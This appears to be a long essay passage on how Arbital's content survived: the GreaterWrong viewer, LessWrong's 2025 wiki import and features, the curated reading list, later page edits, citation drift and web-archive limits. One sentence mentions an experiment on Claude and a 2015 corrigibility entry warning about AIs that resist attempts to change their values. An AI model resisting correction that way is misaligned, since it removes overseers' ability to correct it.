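The preserved help pages also describe a site that no longer exists. "Arbital page" still tells readers to click an Edit button with a pencil icon, or to start a new page with the compose button in the bottom right corner. A newcomer arriving from a search engine could easily look for these buttons before realising the instructions are outdated.

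Even so, Habryka was "very glad" to have the viewer and called it a really good resource for linking to. Someone who follows a link to find out what the orthogonality thesis is needs a page that opens quickly and explains it, and most of the missing features don't affect that. They matter to someone who wants to study a subject in order, compare several explanations, or see where other readers disagreed. Habryka and Nesov both knew the site well, but neither gave figures for how many people used it.

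### The viewer in 2026

GreaterWrong kept its Arbital viewer after the LessWrong import. Its About page, which search engines indexed in May 2026, still lists Arbital as one of the three sites it covers, and readers can report faults through an issue tracker, by email or on a chat channel.

GreaterWrong also has a separate view of the LessWrong wiki that is easy to confuse with the Arbital viewer. Pages in the wiki view, such as *World Modeling*, combine a wiki entry with a list of LessWrong posts on the subject. Arbital's public pages became part of the LessWrong wiki in 2025, so GreaterWrong can now show the same Arbital page from two sources, in similar designs.

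| | Arbital viewer | GreaterWrong's view of the LessWrong wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Address | arbital.greaterwrong.com | greaterwrong.com, under `/tag/` |
| Source of the text | Probably a stored copy from 2019 | LessWrong's API |
| Edits made on LessWrong since the import | Probably absent | Included |
| If arbital.com closes | Probably unaffected | Unaffected |
| If LessWrong closes | Probably unaffected | No source for new or changed pages |

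For most pages, readers may see no difference between the viewer and LessWrong's wiki. The opening of "Arbital page", for example, has the same wording in both. But LessWrong's editors can change the wiki's text, which is a reason to prefer the viewer for what an Arbital author wrote and the wiki for the latest version.

The viewer's future depends mostly on its two maintainers, saturn and Said Achmiz. In 2018, saturn was happy to keep working on GreaterWrong "as long as LW 2.0 seems like a viable community". In August 2025, Habryka banned Achmiz from LessWrong for three years, explaining the decision in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, but the viewer's pages still appeared in search indexes a year later.

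The viewer and emmab's static copy on obormot.net may also depend on some of the same people. GreaterWrong keeps its issue tracker on OborWiki, which is on the same domain, and one commenter in 2019 remembered that Achmiz was interested in hosting a static version of Arbital. Achmiz probably runs that domain, so one person's decision to stop could affect both.

If both maintainers stopped, somebody else could take over more easily than at Arbital, because GreaterWrong's source code is public. A programmer can start a basic server by installing a Lisp compiler and a small database library, downloading four code repositories and running one command. The published instructions are for a LessWrong viewer, so a new host would still have to load Arbital's pages, which emmab's scrape contains.

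## The import into the LessWrong wiki

On 20 February 2025 the LessWrong team announced that it had moved Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's own wiki, where people can keep editing them. The team also rebuilt many of the features missing from the 2019 copies, which emmab and clone of saturn had made to keep Arbital's text readable.

### Why the team moved the pages

By then arbital.com barely worked. The team wrote in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that it had chosen to move the content with MIRI's help "rather than try to keep it afloat". Repairing the site would have meant keeping its old software running indefinitely, while LessWrong already had programmers and a working wiki. Moving the pages probably took more work at first, but it left the team with only one site to maintain.

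Habryka also saw the import as a way to get more wiki-like writing onto LessWrong, meaning pages that their authors keep updating and that readers can use as stable references. In the remark that Gwern quotes, he was mainly wondering how to do this. LessWrong posts are usually tied to the week they appear. Users had never really been able to write personal wiki pages there, mostly because other readers would have had no good way to find them. Habryka thought importing Arbital might be a natural time for "a final push" to change this.

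The team did not specify MIRI's part in the work. MIRI could probably give the team access to the database, since Andreev had planned to hand Arbital's software to MIRI. In that case, the team would not have needed to scrape the site.

The team also did not define "public content", which presumably excludes unpublished drafts and private areas. The team seems to have imported public pages broadly. Besides the alignment and mathematics pages, the wiki now holds the company's own plans, including the 2016 page in which alexei and Eric B guessed that Arbital would one day replace LessWrong. One of the child pages listed beneath it is titled "Arbital norms should encourage nitpicking". On Arbital, a full sentence like this was usually the title of a claim, so the import apparently covered claim pages too.

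### What had to change in LessWrong's wiki

LessWrong's wiki was built around tags, which are labels that users attach to posts on a subject. Each tag has a page that describes the subject and lists the posts. This works for broad topics, but many Arbital pages explain a single definition or one step in an argument and have no posts to list.

The team had already met this problem in an earlier import. The first version of LessWrong had a companion wiki that ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and in 2020 the team moved its contents into the new tag system. Ruby, in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, divided the pages into three groups:

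- 76 pages became new tags;
- 111 pages merged with existing tags, which meant copying over their revision histories and combining the texts by hand;
- the others became "wiki-only" pages, which look like tag pages but cannot be attached to posts.

Arbital's pages needed the wiki-only type, but ordinary users could not create pages of this type. The team gave them that ability as part of the import. Otherwise, users could have edited an imported page on, say, group theory without being able to add a similar one.

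The team also redesigned the wiki pages and released the new design a few weeks before the import, which it said was to find bugs and see how many people complained. The design resembles that of LessWrong posts, except that the table of contents is always visible. LessWrong supplies this table itself, which probably explains why Bruylant's `[toc:]` command does not appear in the LessWrong version of the page on discussion.

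The third change was a new Concepts page, which serves as the wiki's main index. One commenter called it a slightly awkward mix of articles and tags, and noticed that many entries had no category. Only administrators could assign categories, and a team member conceded that this "perhaps requires more thought".

### How text, names and dates came across

The announcement describes the new features in detail but not the program that converted the pages. The converted pages show some of what the program did.

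The import handled ordinary formatting well. The page by alexei and Eric B kept its headings, nested lists and seven notes, which now appear as numbered footnotes. Its byline uses short names, like those people use on LessWrong, whereas Arbital's records give full names, so the team probably matched Arbital's users to LessWrong accounts where it could. The byline of Chimes's *Category theory* gives his full name, followed by "et al.", perhaps because there was no older account to match.

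The dates are less consistent. The wiki lists the last update of the 2016 page as 20 December 2016, which must come from Arbital. It lists the last update of the category theory page as 19 February 2025, and the announcement went up less than an hour into 20 February, Universal Time. Somebody may have corrected the mathematics just before the launch, but more likely a team member or a script altered some detail while preparing the import. Readers who trust the date could mistake a text from Arbital's active years for a new one.

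It is unclear whether the team imported earlier drafts of Arbital's pages. The team extended LessWrong's edit history page to cover lenses, summaries and page details as well as the main text, but did not say how far back an imported page's history goes. If the team imported older versions from the database, LessWrong may be the only public source for them, because emmab's scrape holds only the text that was current when the program ran. One commenter complained that user profiles listed every edit separately, and wanted a list of the wiki and Arbital articles that a given user had worked on. The complaint could fit an import of the full history, but it may have been about edits to LessWrong's own wiki.

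At least some of the old comments survived. The wiki shows 27 comments under the page by alexei and Eric B. Under the imported page "More about Arbital", a commenter suggests that Arbital's developers look to the forum software Discourse for ideas, so that comment must date from when Arbital still had developers. It is unclear whether comments on particular passages are still attached to those passages.

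### Lenses as a way to disagree

LessWrong users can now add lenses to any wiki page through the menu beside the Like button. Each lens appears as a tab with its own URL.

When a commenter asked what lenses were for, Habryka answered under the announcement that the central problem of any wiki is deciding which edits to accept. On Wikipedia, he said, he often reads a page on a subject he knows and thinks he could write a much better one. But rewriting a whole page takes a lot of effort, and the previous author, who is attached to the old version, will usually argue for undoing the change. With lenses, the new author can:

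1. leave the existing page alone and write a rival version as a lens;
2. get readers for it straight away, because it appears as a tab on the same page;
3. move ahead of the old version if more people like it, since LessWrong sorts lenses by likes.

Habryka also hoped lenses would make the wiki feel less like the work of a committee, because each lens can keep its author's voice.

In the earlier exchange, Gwern had doubted that wikis with several versions of each page could work. Gwern argued that people tired of Wikipedia's need for consensus had often founded such wikis, which had usually become inactive. A wiki has so few active editors that parallel versions divide their work, and editors soon abandon the versions they started. Gwern gave Arbital as an example. The successful wikis Gwern knew of had one agreed version of each page and a small group who did most of the editing.

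Gwern proposed a compromise in which each page would have a consensus entry that anyone could edit, followed by personal entries that only their authors could edit. Habryka replied that this overlooked a harder problem, that people divide a subject into concepts in different ways. He suggested that video game wikis do well because the programmers have already divided the game into enemies, levels and so on, whereas in less orderly subjects authors may not even agree on which pages should exist. Gwern answered that a personal entry would not need a consensus entry above it, so authors could name and divide their concepts as they liked.

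LessWrong's lenses, like Gwern's proposal, allow a new version to appear alongside the old one. But the versions are in separate tabs instead of on one long page, and the most popular can appear first. Lenses do not solve the shortage of writers. Habryka acknowledged this in a footnote to his explanation, saying that choosing between edits becomes the central problem only once people care about the wiki at all.

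Arbital's history supports Gwern here, since it had lenses from early on and still could not find enough authors. The mathematician who compared Arbital with Math StackExchange in the comments on the *Arbital postmortem* gave two further reasons for not writing. One was having to fit into somebody else's way of framing a subject, which a lens does help with. The other was that readers could understand the new page only if other people's pages, which the mathematician had not checked, were also clear. A lens may not solve this second problem, because a lens on logarithms can still depend on somebody else's page about exponents.

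Several commenters on the announcement disliked the name "lens". They suggested "variant", "alternative", "version", "viewpoint" and "perspective", and disagreed about whether "perspective" was a metaphor. One found "lens" disorienting because it suggested a computer-generated view of the same data, when the lenses were separately written texts. Another was glad that LessWrong displayed them as plain tabs.

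The argument over the name also showed that people had different ideas of what a lens was. One commenter assumed it gave one person's opinionated view of a topic. Another said it was a version for a particular audience, such as machine learning programmers or ordinary readers. Arbital's example of the two explanations of derivatives fits the second meaning, while Habryka's argument depends more on the first. The difference affects how useful the sorting by likes is. Likes are a reasonable way to choose between two authors' rival explanations for the same audience, but if one version is for beginners and the other for specialists, the order mostly shows which group visits the page more.

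### Likes and the order of pages

Before the import, LessWrong users could vote on individual revisions of a wiki page. The team had hoped that this would reward good contributors, but it "didn't quite work out", and votes on revisions would never have shown readers which pages were good. With the import, the team replaced these votes with likes modelled on Arbital's. Users can like a page or a single lens, and everyone can see who did. Likes affect where a page appears in the Concepts list, but not the author's karma.

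Each like counts as much as the user's strong vote, the heavier of LessWrong's two kinds of vote. Strong votes carry more weight for users with more karma, so a score of 50 can come from far fewer than 50 people.

A page's place in the list depends on its highest-scoring lens, counting the main text as a lens. In the team's example, Page A's main text scores 30 and one of its other lenses scores 50, while Page B scores 40, so Page A comes first.

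If LessWrong averaged the scores instead, Page A would also have 40 and the two pages would tie. Averaging would also discourage new lenses, because a lens that nobody had liked yet would lower a popular page's score. If LessWrong added the scores, Page A would have 80, and people could move a page up the list by adding mediocre lenses. Under the rule the team chose, a new lens can raise a page's score but never lower it. One good lens can still raise the score of a page whose main text is poor, although this hardly matters if readers see the most popular lens first.

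A commenter objected that the rule made useful tags hard to find. Readers had to click many times to reach "Rationality Quotes", for example, which had 136 tagged posts but no likes. The commenter suggested ranking pages by (k + 10) × (t + 10), where k is the score and t the number of tagged posts. Most of the pages imported from Arbital were never meant to collect posts, so under this formula even good ones would have ranked below tags with many posts. "Rationality Quotes" would get 10 × 146, or 1,460, and a page with no tagged posts would need a score above 136 to beat it.

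The team member who replied did not think a page should generally rank high in the list for having many tagged posts, and preferred to leave the order to people's judgement. Anyone who thought "Rationality Quotes" should be higher could like the page.

At first, very few people made that judgement. The same team member said that much of the score total came from when they and a colleague, Ben Pace, went through the pages. This also suggests that likes from Arbital counted for little in the new ranking, if the team imported them at all.

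### Summaries, redlinks and claims

Authors can now write custom summaries for any wiki page on LessWrong, as they could on Arbital. If a page has several, the hover preview shows them as titled tabs. Custom summaries help when a page begins with a long example or a warning and the first paragraph does not define the term.

Redlinks work again too. An author makes one by linking to a wiki page that doesn't exist yet, and any user can then write it.

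The team brought back claims partly by reviving an old LessWrong feature that let authors embed interactive predictions in posts. The feature had relied on a service run by Ought, a research organisation. When Ought closed the service, the team imported the existing questions and answers and made them read-only. It considered these predictions almost identical to Arbital's claims, so it restored the feature and made it available on the wiki. The two may differ in some respects, because Arbital also had claims on which users recorded a degree of agreement instead of a probability. The announcement does not mention what happened to the votes that users had already cast on Arbital.

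The team also added inline reacts, which let readers attach a small reaction to a particular passage. These serve some of the same purposes as Arbital's comments on selected text, but a reaction isn't enough to explain an objection.

### What LessWrong kept only on imported pages

The import kept Arbital's paths, requisites, page speeds and relationships in a limited, read-only form. A page's speed indicates how quickly its explanation moves, and relationships include the links between parent and child pages. The team wanted to preserve the structure of Arbital's content as far as possible, but did not build the tools authors would need to use these features on new pages.

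Chimes's page shows what remains of the requisites. A line under the title lists its requirements as "Function, Math 1, Isomorphism, Morphism". Three of these are mathematical concepts, and "Math 1" stands for a general level of comfort with mathematics. Readers can use the line to see that they may find the page difficult and what to look up first. On Arbital, a program also used this information to work out a reading order for each person.

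When somebody asked under the *Arbital postmortem* which features LessWrong could adopt, Andreev replied that a system for linking pages into sequences by their requisites would be hard to make, but that nearly everything else was modular. The import closely matches this division. LessWrong rebuilt lenses, summaries, redlinks, claims and likes, each of which works on a single page, and froze the features that depend on accurate information about many pages.

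The frozen network will gradually become less useful. If somebody writes a clearer introduction to morphisms, they cannot mark it as teaching that requisite, so Arbital's reading orders won't include it. The effect should be small at first, because Arbital's mathematics pages mostly refer to one another, and it will grow only if people add many new pages.

The team's list of features does not include Arbital's question-and-answer system. Andreev had called it "pretty nifty", but so few people used Arbital that the system received almost no questions, and he had come to see maintaining it as pointless.

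### Faults that readers found

Readers reported few faults in the comments on the two launch posts. The second post, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, appeared a minute after the announcement and presented a selection of the imported pages.

The clearest conversion fault was on the category theory page. A commenter found an ungrammatical phrase there and guessed that the import had dropped an "s" from the end of a link, "terminal object". This is plausible because a bare link on Arbital displayed the title of the page it led to, and such titles are normally singular. The import may have dropped a letter typed just after the link, or replaced the author's plural wording with the title. The copy of the page in emmab's raw data should show which.

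Although an error like this is easy to fix on one page, it is hard to find across a whole wiki because most readers would take a missing "s" for a typo and read on. Arbital's pages contain many links, and if the program mishandled one kind of link, it probably did so everywhere that kind occurred. The commenter described the errors as typos "in the articles" and gave category theory as one example, so other articles may have been affected.

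The other problems concerned the launch post more than the imported pages. Its link to the page on pivotal acts was broken, and the team fixed it. All the links failed in the version that LessWrong emailed, because their addresses left out the site's name. A browser on lesswrong.com fills in the name, but an email program cannot. Another reader found that part of the list scrolled sideways in Chrome on an Android phone, but a second person could not reproduce the problem.

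One complaint was that Arbital's essays fitted poorly into a wiki built for tags. A reader wanted to dispute part of the argument in "Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals", which defends the orthogonality thesis against an objection. Clicking the comment button hid the article and opened a box for discussing the "wikitag" and proposing changes to it, but the reader had no changes to propose. A team member agreed that the wording emphasized changes too much, but thought comments should be less prominent on wiki pages than on posts because more of the comments would be out of date.

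### Whether the features were worth saving

LessWrong's developers had wanted some of Arbital's features for seven years. In the 2018 discussion under the *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev said that he most missed claims and "greenlinks" (links with hover summaries). One developer replied that they wanted both so much that they had to restrain themselves from building them immediately, but thought the team should first finish moving to LessWrong's permanent address and import the site's old content.

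Another commenter was enthusiastic about greenlinks but less sure about claims. People vote for a text because they agree with it, appreciate it or feel inspired by it, and the commenter worried that a separate kind of vote for each reason would be too much. Someone else had the same instinct, but said they used Facebook's reactions all the time and learned something from them. LessWrong's wiki now has likes, claims and inline reacts, so the team evidently decided that readers could handle several ways of responding to a text.

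The main sceptic was the 2019 commenter under emmab's post who estimated that Arbital's wiki features added about 30% in value at most. The comment gives no calculation, though it refers to an earlier analysis. Andreev's recollections offer some support for this scepticism. He wrote that many people loved the guide to Bayes' rule, but that he could not tell whether Arbital's format had helped or whether Yudkowsky had simply written it well. The team had improved the guide using figures on how many readers kept going, but it never published a comparison with a plain version.

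Even if the 30% estimate is right, it does not show that LessWrong wasted its effort. The commenter was comparing Arbital with publication "in a pre-existing format and venue", and that comparison is a good argument against spending years on a new platform. In 2025 LessWrong was an existing venue, and it already had link previews and some experience with embedded predictions. It could therefore add these features with much less work than Arbital had put into inventing them, and they would work on all of its wiki pages. Habryka did say that the smaller parts of the interface had taken a lot of work, but he gave no figure.

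The features most worth saving are those that contain writing. A lens is a page of explanation, and a custom summary is a paragraph an author wrote for readers who would read no further. If the team had imported only the main texts, it would have lost this material or, as in the GreaterWrong viewer, separated the lenses from their pages. There is less reason to save claims, which are useful only if people vote on them, and least reason to save the software that chose a reading order, which even Arbital's own team had struggled to test.

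## The reading list and later editing of the imported pages

Arbital had a program that worked out reading orders. LessWrong did not rebuild it, which left newcomers to the imported pages with no obvious place to start, so the team wrote a reading order by hand. The resulting list, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, has 38 numbered entries in two tiers of 19. It exists as a wiki page and as a fixed copy, which the team published as a post so more people would see it.

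### How the team chose and ordered the pages

The team first picked about twenty pages that it found especially engaging and valuable. It then paid test readers to review the choices, and ordered the pages by their reactions and its own taste. The first tier matches that number, since its 19 entries cover 20 pages (one entry pairs "Convergent instrumental strategies" with "Instrumental pressure"). The team did not say how it chose the second tier or whether the test readers saw it. It called the first tier "a good reading experience" and the second high-quality work that is less accessible or interests fewer people.

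The list runs roughly from best to worst, except that major prerequisites come before the pages that need them. "Epistemic and instrumental efficiency", which defines the phrase "smarter than you" more precisely, therefore comes just before "Corporations vs. superintelligences", which applies the idea to companies.

The team must have interpreted "major" loosely. On Arbital, the orthogonality thesis page, number 4 on the list, has "Paperclip maximizer" as a requisite, but the list leaves it out. This omission does little harm, because the orthogonality page explains its paperclip example from scratch. The category theory page, number 22, is a bigger problem because none of its four requisites is on the list.

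Most entries are about alignment. "Mindcrime", for example, considers whether people building artificial minds might create beings that can suffer. The list also has the guide to Bayes' rule, a page on the different sizes of infinity, and an introduction to economics for AI researchers worried about unemployment. The list's introduction praises the logarithm guide as highly as the Bayes guide, but the logarithm guide isn't one of the 38 entries. "Advanced agent properties" appears twice, at numbers 13 and 24, with a different description each time.

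Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the selection or the order. The team says so in a footnote, which readers could easily miss under a title that begins with Yudkowsky's first name. The title also gives Yudkowsky too much credit, since the list includes pages by Soares and Chimes.

### Whether the articles were lost

Anyone who knew about the pages could have read them before 2025. emmab's copies and the GreaterWrong viewer had been online since June 2019, and arbital.com still worked some of the time. In the introduction, the team makes a more modest claim than the one in the title, writing that most of the content "has not been as widely read as warranted by its quality" and suggesting that this may be because Arbital never became popular.

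By 2018, a commenter on the *Arbital postmortem* had complained that nobody on LessWrong linked to Yudkowsky's alignment pages. The commenter had searched Google for links to arbital.com and found none on the old or new LessWrong, except in the LessWrong wiki, which had few readers. The search was weak evidence, because Google never listed every link to a site. Another commenter had linked to "Rescuing the utility function" in a post, but had discovered the Arbital pages by accident, when somebody on a research forum mentioned that Yudkowsky was writing on Arbital.

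A third person doubted that the lack of publicity was an oversight. They argued that Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers just by sharing the best essays on Facebook once a month. They thought it more likely that he had decided to keep readers away from an unfinished product.

Andreev's history of the project supports this. He recalls telling Yudkowsky in 2015 that without users they couldn't find out whether they were building the right thing. Yudkowsky held that he could judge this himself and could bring in users as soon as the product was ready. In the same comments, a commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, wrote that none of the versions the team built had seemed likely to attract many users.

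This can't explain why so few people read the pages after 2017, when there was no better version to wait for. The slow site probably put some readers off, but the faster copies made in 2019 didn't attract much attention either. On LessWrong, the reading list has 208 points, nearly four times as many as the announcement of the GreaterWrong viewer. The comparison is rough, since LessWrong's readership and voting may have changed a lot in six years.

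The moderator who chose the reading list as a "curated" post, which LessWrong promotes to more readers, wrote that the pages had sharpened their understanding even of familiar ideas, such as corrigibility. The moderator also said that the concept of epistemic and instrumental efficiency (number 7 on the list) was new to them. If a LessWrong moderator didn't know the idea, many ordinary readers probably didn't either. "Lost" therefore fairly describes how little attention the pages got, though they were easier to open than the word suggests.

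### Editing somebody else's argument

The import also made the pages editable again. In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team welcomed edits, especially to stubs and other incomplete pages. But it said it would set a "substantially higher bar" for edits to high-quality pages, particularly those written in a single author's voice. It did not define this bar or say who would enforce it.

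Arbital's essays are unusual material for a wiki. Under the guidelines for LessWrong's first wiki, original content and long arguments belonged in blog posts, and the wiki was for quick explanations of concepts. Many of Arbital's best pages are original content and long arguments. Rewriting a step in Yudkowsky's argument may lead readers to think he holds a view that he doesn't, whereas the worst result of rewriting a summary of common knowledge is a poor summary. The byline on the orthogonality page, "Edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al.", doesn't show who wrote which sentence. Editors who want to make larger changes can write a lens instead.

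LessWrong records each edit to a page in that page's history, with a version number, a date, and the words added and removed. The history also includes comments and every use of the page as a tag, which can make the edits hard to find. In a copy of the corrigibility page's history from about April 2025, eleven entries record someone tagging a post, and seven record a change to the page or one of its lenses.

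The histories also show that the team imported earlier versions of at least some pages, something the announcement had left unclear. The orthogonality page has 33 recorded versions, and readers can still see what Yudkowsky changed in July 2017.

Comments stay the same when the page they discuss is edited. Anton Geraschenko (2016) objected in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on the orthogonality page, that people could defend the thesis in a sense that was true but useless, then rely on it in a sense that was useful but implausible. Yudkowsky has revised the page several times since, so a reader who sees only the latest text can't tell whether the objection still applies or whether it led to one of the revisions. emmab's static copy gives the comment its own dated page, so a reader can at least check which revisions came later.

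### What people have changed

Two well-known pages have been edited very little since the import, according to their histories. One is *Orthogonality Thesis* on the Alignment Forum, a companion site that shows the same wiki pages as LessWrong. Its history lists a single edit, on 20 February 2025, which replaced 22 characters with 23. The edit was probably to a link or a formula, because the page's main arguments have the same wording as in a GreaterWrong viewer copy from April 2024.

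Yudkowsky had made a more important change on 19 November 2023, to the definition of the strong form of the thesis. The old definition was that, beyond the difficulty of the goal itself, there is no extra difficulty "in creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal". Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* now has "in the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a goal" instead. The history doesn't date this change directly, but the November edit added 28 characters and removed 17, which matches exactly.

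The old wording could suggest that building an AI with good goals is no harder than building any other AI, which Yudkowsky and most alignment researchers would deny. The new wording is only about which kinds of agent are possible.

The edit's new wording had reached the GreaterWrong viewer's copy of the page, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, by April 2024. Yudkowsky must therefore have been able to edit arbital.com in late 2023, perhaps from a browser that was still logged in. The viewer also can't simply be a frozen copy from June 2019, although other evidence pointed that way. Either it was still getting pages from arbital.com, or clone of saturn had updated the stored copy.

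The other page is the Alignment Forum's *Corrigibility*. By about April 2025, two users had made five edits to its main text. Three of these, on the day of the announcement, changed a few characters at most, and the other two came on 23 March. The effects are visible in a comparison of LessWrong's *Corrigibility* with the viewer's copy, Arbital's *Corrigibility*:

- Someone corrected "investigate" to "investigated".
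- The longest edit added 119 characters. These probably include the heading "Further reading and references" at the end of the page, which the viewer's copy doesn't have.
- The link "interruptibility" now begins with a capital letter in the middle of a sentence. This may be the same conversion fault that a reader found on the category theory page.

None of this affects the argument, and the editors left alone some parts that clearly needed work. The section on utility indifference, a proposal for making an AI not care whether anyone presses its off-switch, still begins with "explain utility indifference", which looks like an author's reminder. There are also notes that certain subsections belong on a different page. A commenter on Arbital had argued that the page described utility indifference inaccurately and offered a better description, but the original one is still there. It seems more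 likely that nobody took the time to fix these parts than that the high bar for edits prevented it, since the team had specifically invited people to improve incomplete pages.

For some readers, the import changed more than all these edits. LessWrong already had its own text about corrigibility, which a user had extended as recently as 30 December 2024. The team moved this text to a lens called "LW Wiki" and made Arbital's text the main page. Readers who click the corrigibility tag on a post from 2024 now see a different explanation from the one that was there when the post was published.

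The reading list has hardly changed either. In August 2026, its wiki page on LessWrong still had the same 38 entries, including both copies of "Advanced agent properties". Two pages and a list are a small sample, and other pages may have changed more. But both pages are in the first tier, so people had good reason to look at them.

### Citing a page that can change

Content drift occurs when the text behind a working link changes after someone has cited it. It can be harder to notice than a broken link because the page opens normally. Suppose a critic in 2022 quoted the old definition of the strong form and objected to the word "creating". A reader who follows the critic's link today won't find that word in the definition and may conclude that the critic misquoted Yudkowsky. The page's history would show the old wording, but few readers will think to check it.

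Some citations depend more on a page's date than on its exact wording. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to people who thought alignment researchers would have found any result of an experiment on the AI model Claude alarming. It links to a "2015 AI alignment wiki entry on corrigibility" to show that researchers had been warning for almost a decade about AIs that resist attempts to change their values. The entry is good evidence only if readers can see that the text is old. LessWrong's corrigibility page shows a last edit on 23 March 2025, so a sceptical reader could easily think the warning came after the experiment.

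The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, cites Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Instrumental Convergence* as a 2025 LessWrong publication. Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital mostly between 2015 and 2017, so the citation makes the text look eight to ten years newer than it probably is. Anyone tracing the history of the idea could mistake this early explanation for a later summary.

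emmab's static copy avoids both problems for text that was on Arbital in 2019. Nobody can edit it through a wiki, and each page begins with its original address, its author and its dates. The copy of Andreev's *Style guidelines*, for instance, shows that he created the page on 13 November 2015 and that its last update was on 6 August 2016. Writers who want to quote an Arbital page exactly can link to this copy, and add the LessWrong link for readers who want the latest version. The GreaterWrong viewer is less suitable for this, since its text has changed at least once since 2019.

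The static copy predates the current definition of the strong form. The most precise way to cite that wording is by the version number in LessWrong's history, which is 1.31.0 for Yudkowsky's November 2023 edit.

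## Broken links, web archive copies and redirects

Several copies of Arbital existed by mid-2019, but previously published links still led to arbital.com. One such link, `arbital.com/p/solomonoff_induction/?l=1hh`, has an unusually well-documented history. It is the address of a long dialogue by Yudkowsky about Solomonoff induction, the theory of ideal prediction.

The GreaterWrong viewer hosts the Arbital dialogue *Solomonoff induction*. In it, Ashley, a computer scientist who has never heard of the theory, questions Blaine, who loves it. Blaine begins with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Blaine thinks Shannon had cleared up a confusion that Poe had, though a computer didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later, and that Solomonoff did the same for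 prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor runs every possible computer program, finds the simplest ones that fit the data so far, and uses them to predict what comes next.

### How an Arbital link fails

Opening an Arbital page took four steps:

1. The browser looked up which server the name arbital.com belonged to.
2. It asked that server for the page and waited for a reply.
3. The server sent a frame for the page, along with the code to fill it.
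4. The code requested the page's record and built the text from it.

If the first step fails, the address doesn't resolve, and the browser reports that it can't find the site. This usually happens because a domain name has expired or somebody has mistyped a link. Nobody seems to have reported this failure for arbital.com, but the faulty links in the emailed version of *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* failed this way because they began with `http://w/`, so browsers looked for a server called "w".

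If the second or third step fails, the reader gets a timeout or an error message. In June 2019, a commenter reported an error of this kind on the dialogue to emmab. The commenter didn't quote the message, so the cause could have been an overloaded server or a fault in that one page.

A failure at the fourth step leaves an empty frame. Arbital's readers in 2017 saw this for several seconds at a time before the text arrived. If the text never arrives, a reader may well think that the author deleted the page. Link checkers can easily miss this failure because many look only at the server's first reply, which may be normal.

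Some of these failures are temporary, and a page that timed out one day might have loaded the next. But someone who clicks a link mid-argument to look up a term is unlikely to come back and try again.

### Copies that the link does not reach

Once two copies had the dialogue, the commenter who had got the error added a note saying so. The note helped readers of that comment, but anyone who had posted the same link elsewhere would have had to correct it separately, and nobody can correct a paper already in print.

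Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue also appeared on LessWrong, as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021). Yudkowsky had asked Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, to tidy up the Arbital material and post it there. Bensinger had moved only a few pieces, partly because the material was already public, "albeit unpolished and out-of-the-way", but a post about the dialogue by the researcher Richard Ngo reminded him how much it deserved a wider audience. In the comments on the repost, Bensinger called Arbital a good resource and encouraged people to browse it as it was, which suggests that arbital.com was usable in March 2021.

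| Date | Where a reader looked | What the reader found |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | The original address on arbital.com | An error |
| June 2019 | emmab's first scrape | No dialogue |
| 28 June 2019 | emmab's second scrape and the GreaterWrong viewer | The dialogue |
| 4 March 2021 | A LessWrong post | The dialogue, with a new discussion below it |
| 20 February 2025 | The reading list for LessWrong's wiki | The dialogue, as entry 23 |
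| December 2025 | The GreaterWrong viewer | The dialogue, at an address with the old lens code |

From 2021, anyone who searched LessWrong could therefore find the text easily, but someone who had only the old link still depended on arbital.com.

The copies also divided the discussion. The 2021 post has 32 comments, and in the highest-rated one, gjm objects to the comparison with chess. gjm points out that Shannon's perfect player needs an enormous but finite amount of computation, and that a weaker version could have run on machines of the time. Solomonoff induction needs an infinite amount, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt that we can learn much from it about any possible machine. People who read the dialogue in emmab's copy won't see this objection, because emmab made the copy two years earlier.

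### What the Wayback Machine can capture

When a link fails, many readers try the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. They enter the dead address, choose a date, and see the page roughly as it was then, if the archive captured it properly.

*Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) describes web archiving as recording the traffic from a web server and replaying it somewhere else. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, requests a page, then the images, scripts and other files the page needs, and stores the server's replies. Later, the archive sends these replies to a reader's browser, which assembles the page from them.

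This works well for a page whose text is in the first reply. It works less well for pages that use JavaScript to load some of their parts or to build the whole page, which *Archiving Deferred Representations Using a Two-Tiered Crawling Approach* (2015) calls "deferred representations". Conventional crawlers of the time, including the Internet Archive's Heritrix, saved the scripts but did not run them. They therefore never requested the data that the scripts would have loaded, and it was missing from the archived page. The 2022 paper reports the same problem with Twitter, whose redesigned pages were hard to replay because the archive lacked some of the JSON files behind them.

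The browser built the text of Arbital's pages from a separate record, so a crawler that didn't run scripts could have saved the frame and code of the Solomonoff page without any of the dialogue.

Two other faults are harder to spot:

- An archived page may load some of its data from the live web. The 2015 paper calls these pages "zombies". On an archived Arbital page from 2017, this could put the current text under the old date, or show an error if the live server no longer answered.
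- The archive may combine a page and data that it captured on different days. This hardly matters for a logo, but on Arbital the data was the text, so a reader could attribute a sentence to the wrong year.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the Wayback Machine's captures of Arbital or a test of how many are readable. The commenters who discussed the failing site in 2019, and those who welcomed the import in 2025, don't mention trying the Wayback Machine. It is unclear whether it has a readable copy of the dialogue. A later crawler may have run the scripts, or a user may have saved particular pages by hand.

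Checking for an archived copy requires the whole address, including `?l=1hh`, because the main page without that code has a different address. It also requires opening the capture, because the list of dates shows that a crawler visited but not that it got the text.

General figures aren't enough to answer the question either, because an average over many sites is weak evidence about a single site with unusual software. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites an early study by Dimitrova and Bugeja (2007) in which the Wayback Machine could supply only about 53% of the decayed online citations they tested, though it was still the most reliable of the systems they tried. The archive has improved a great deal since then.

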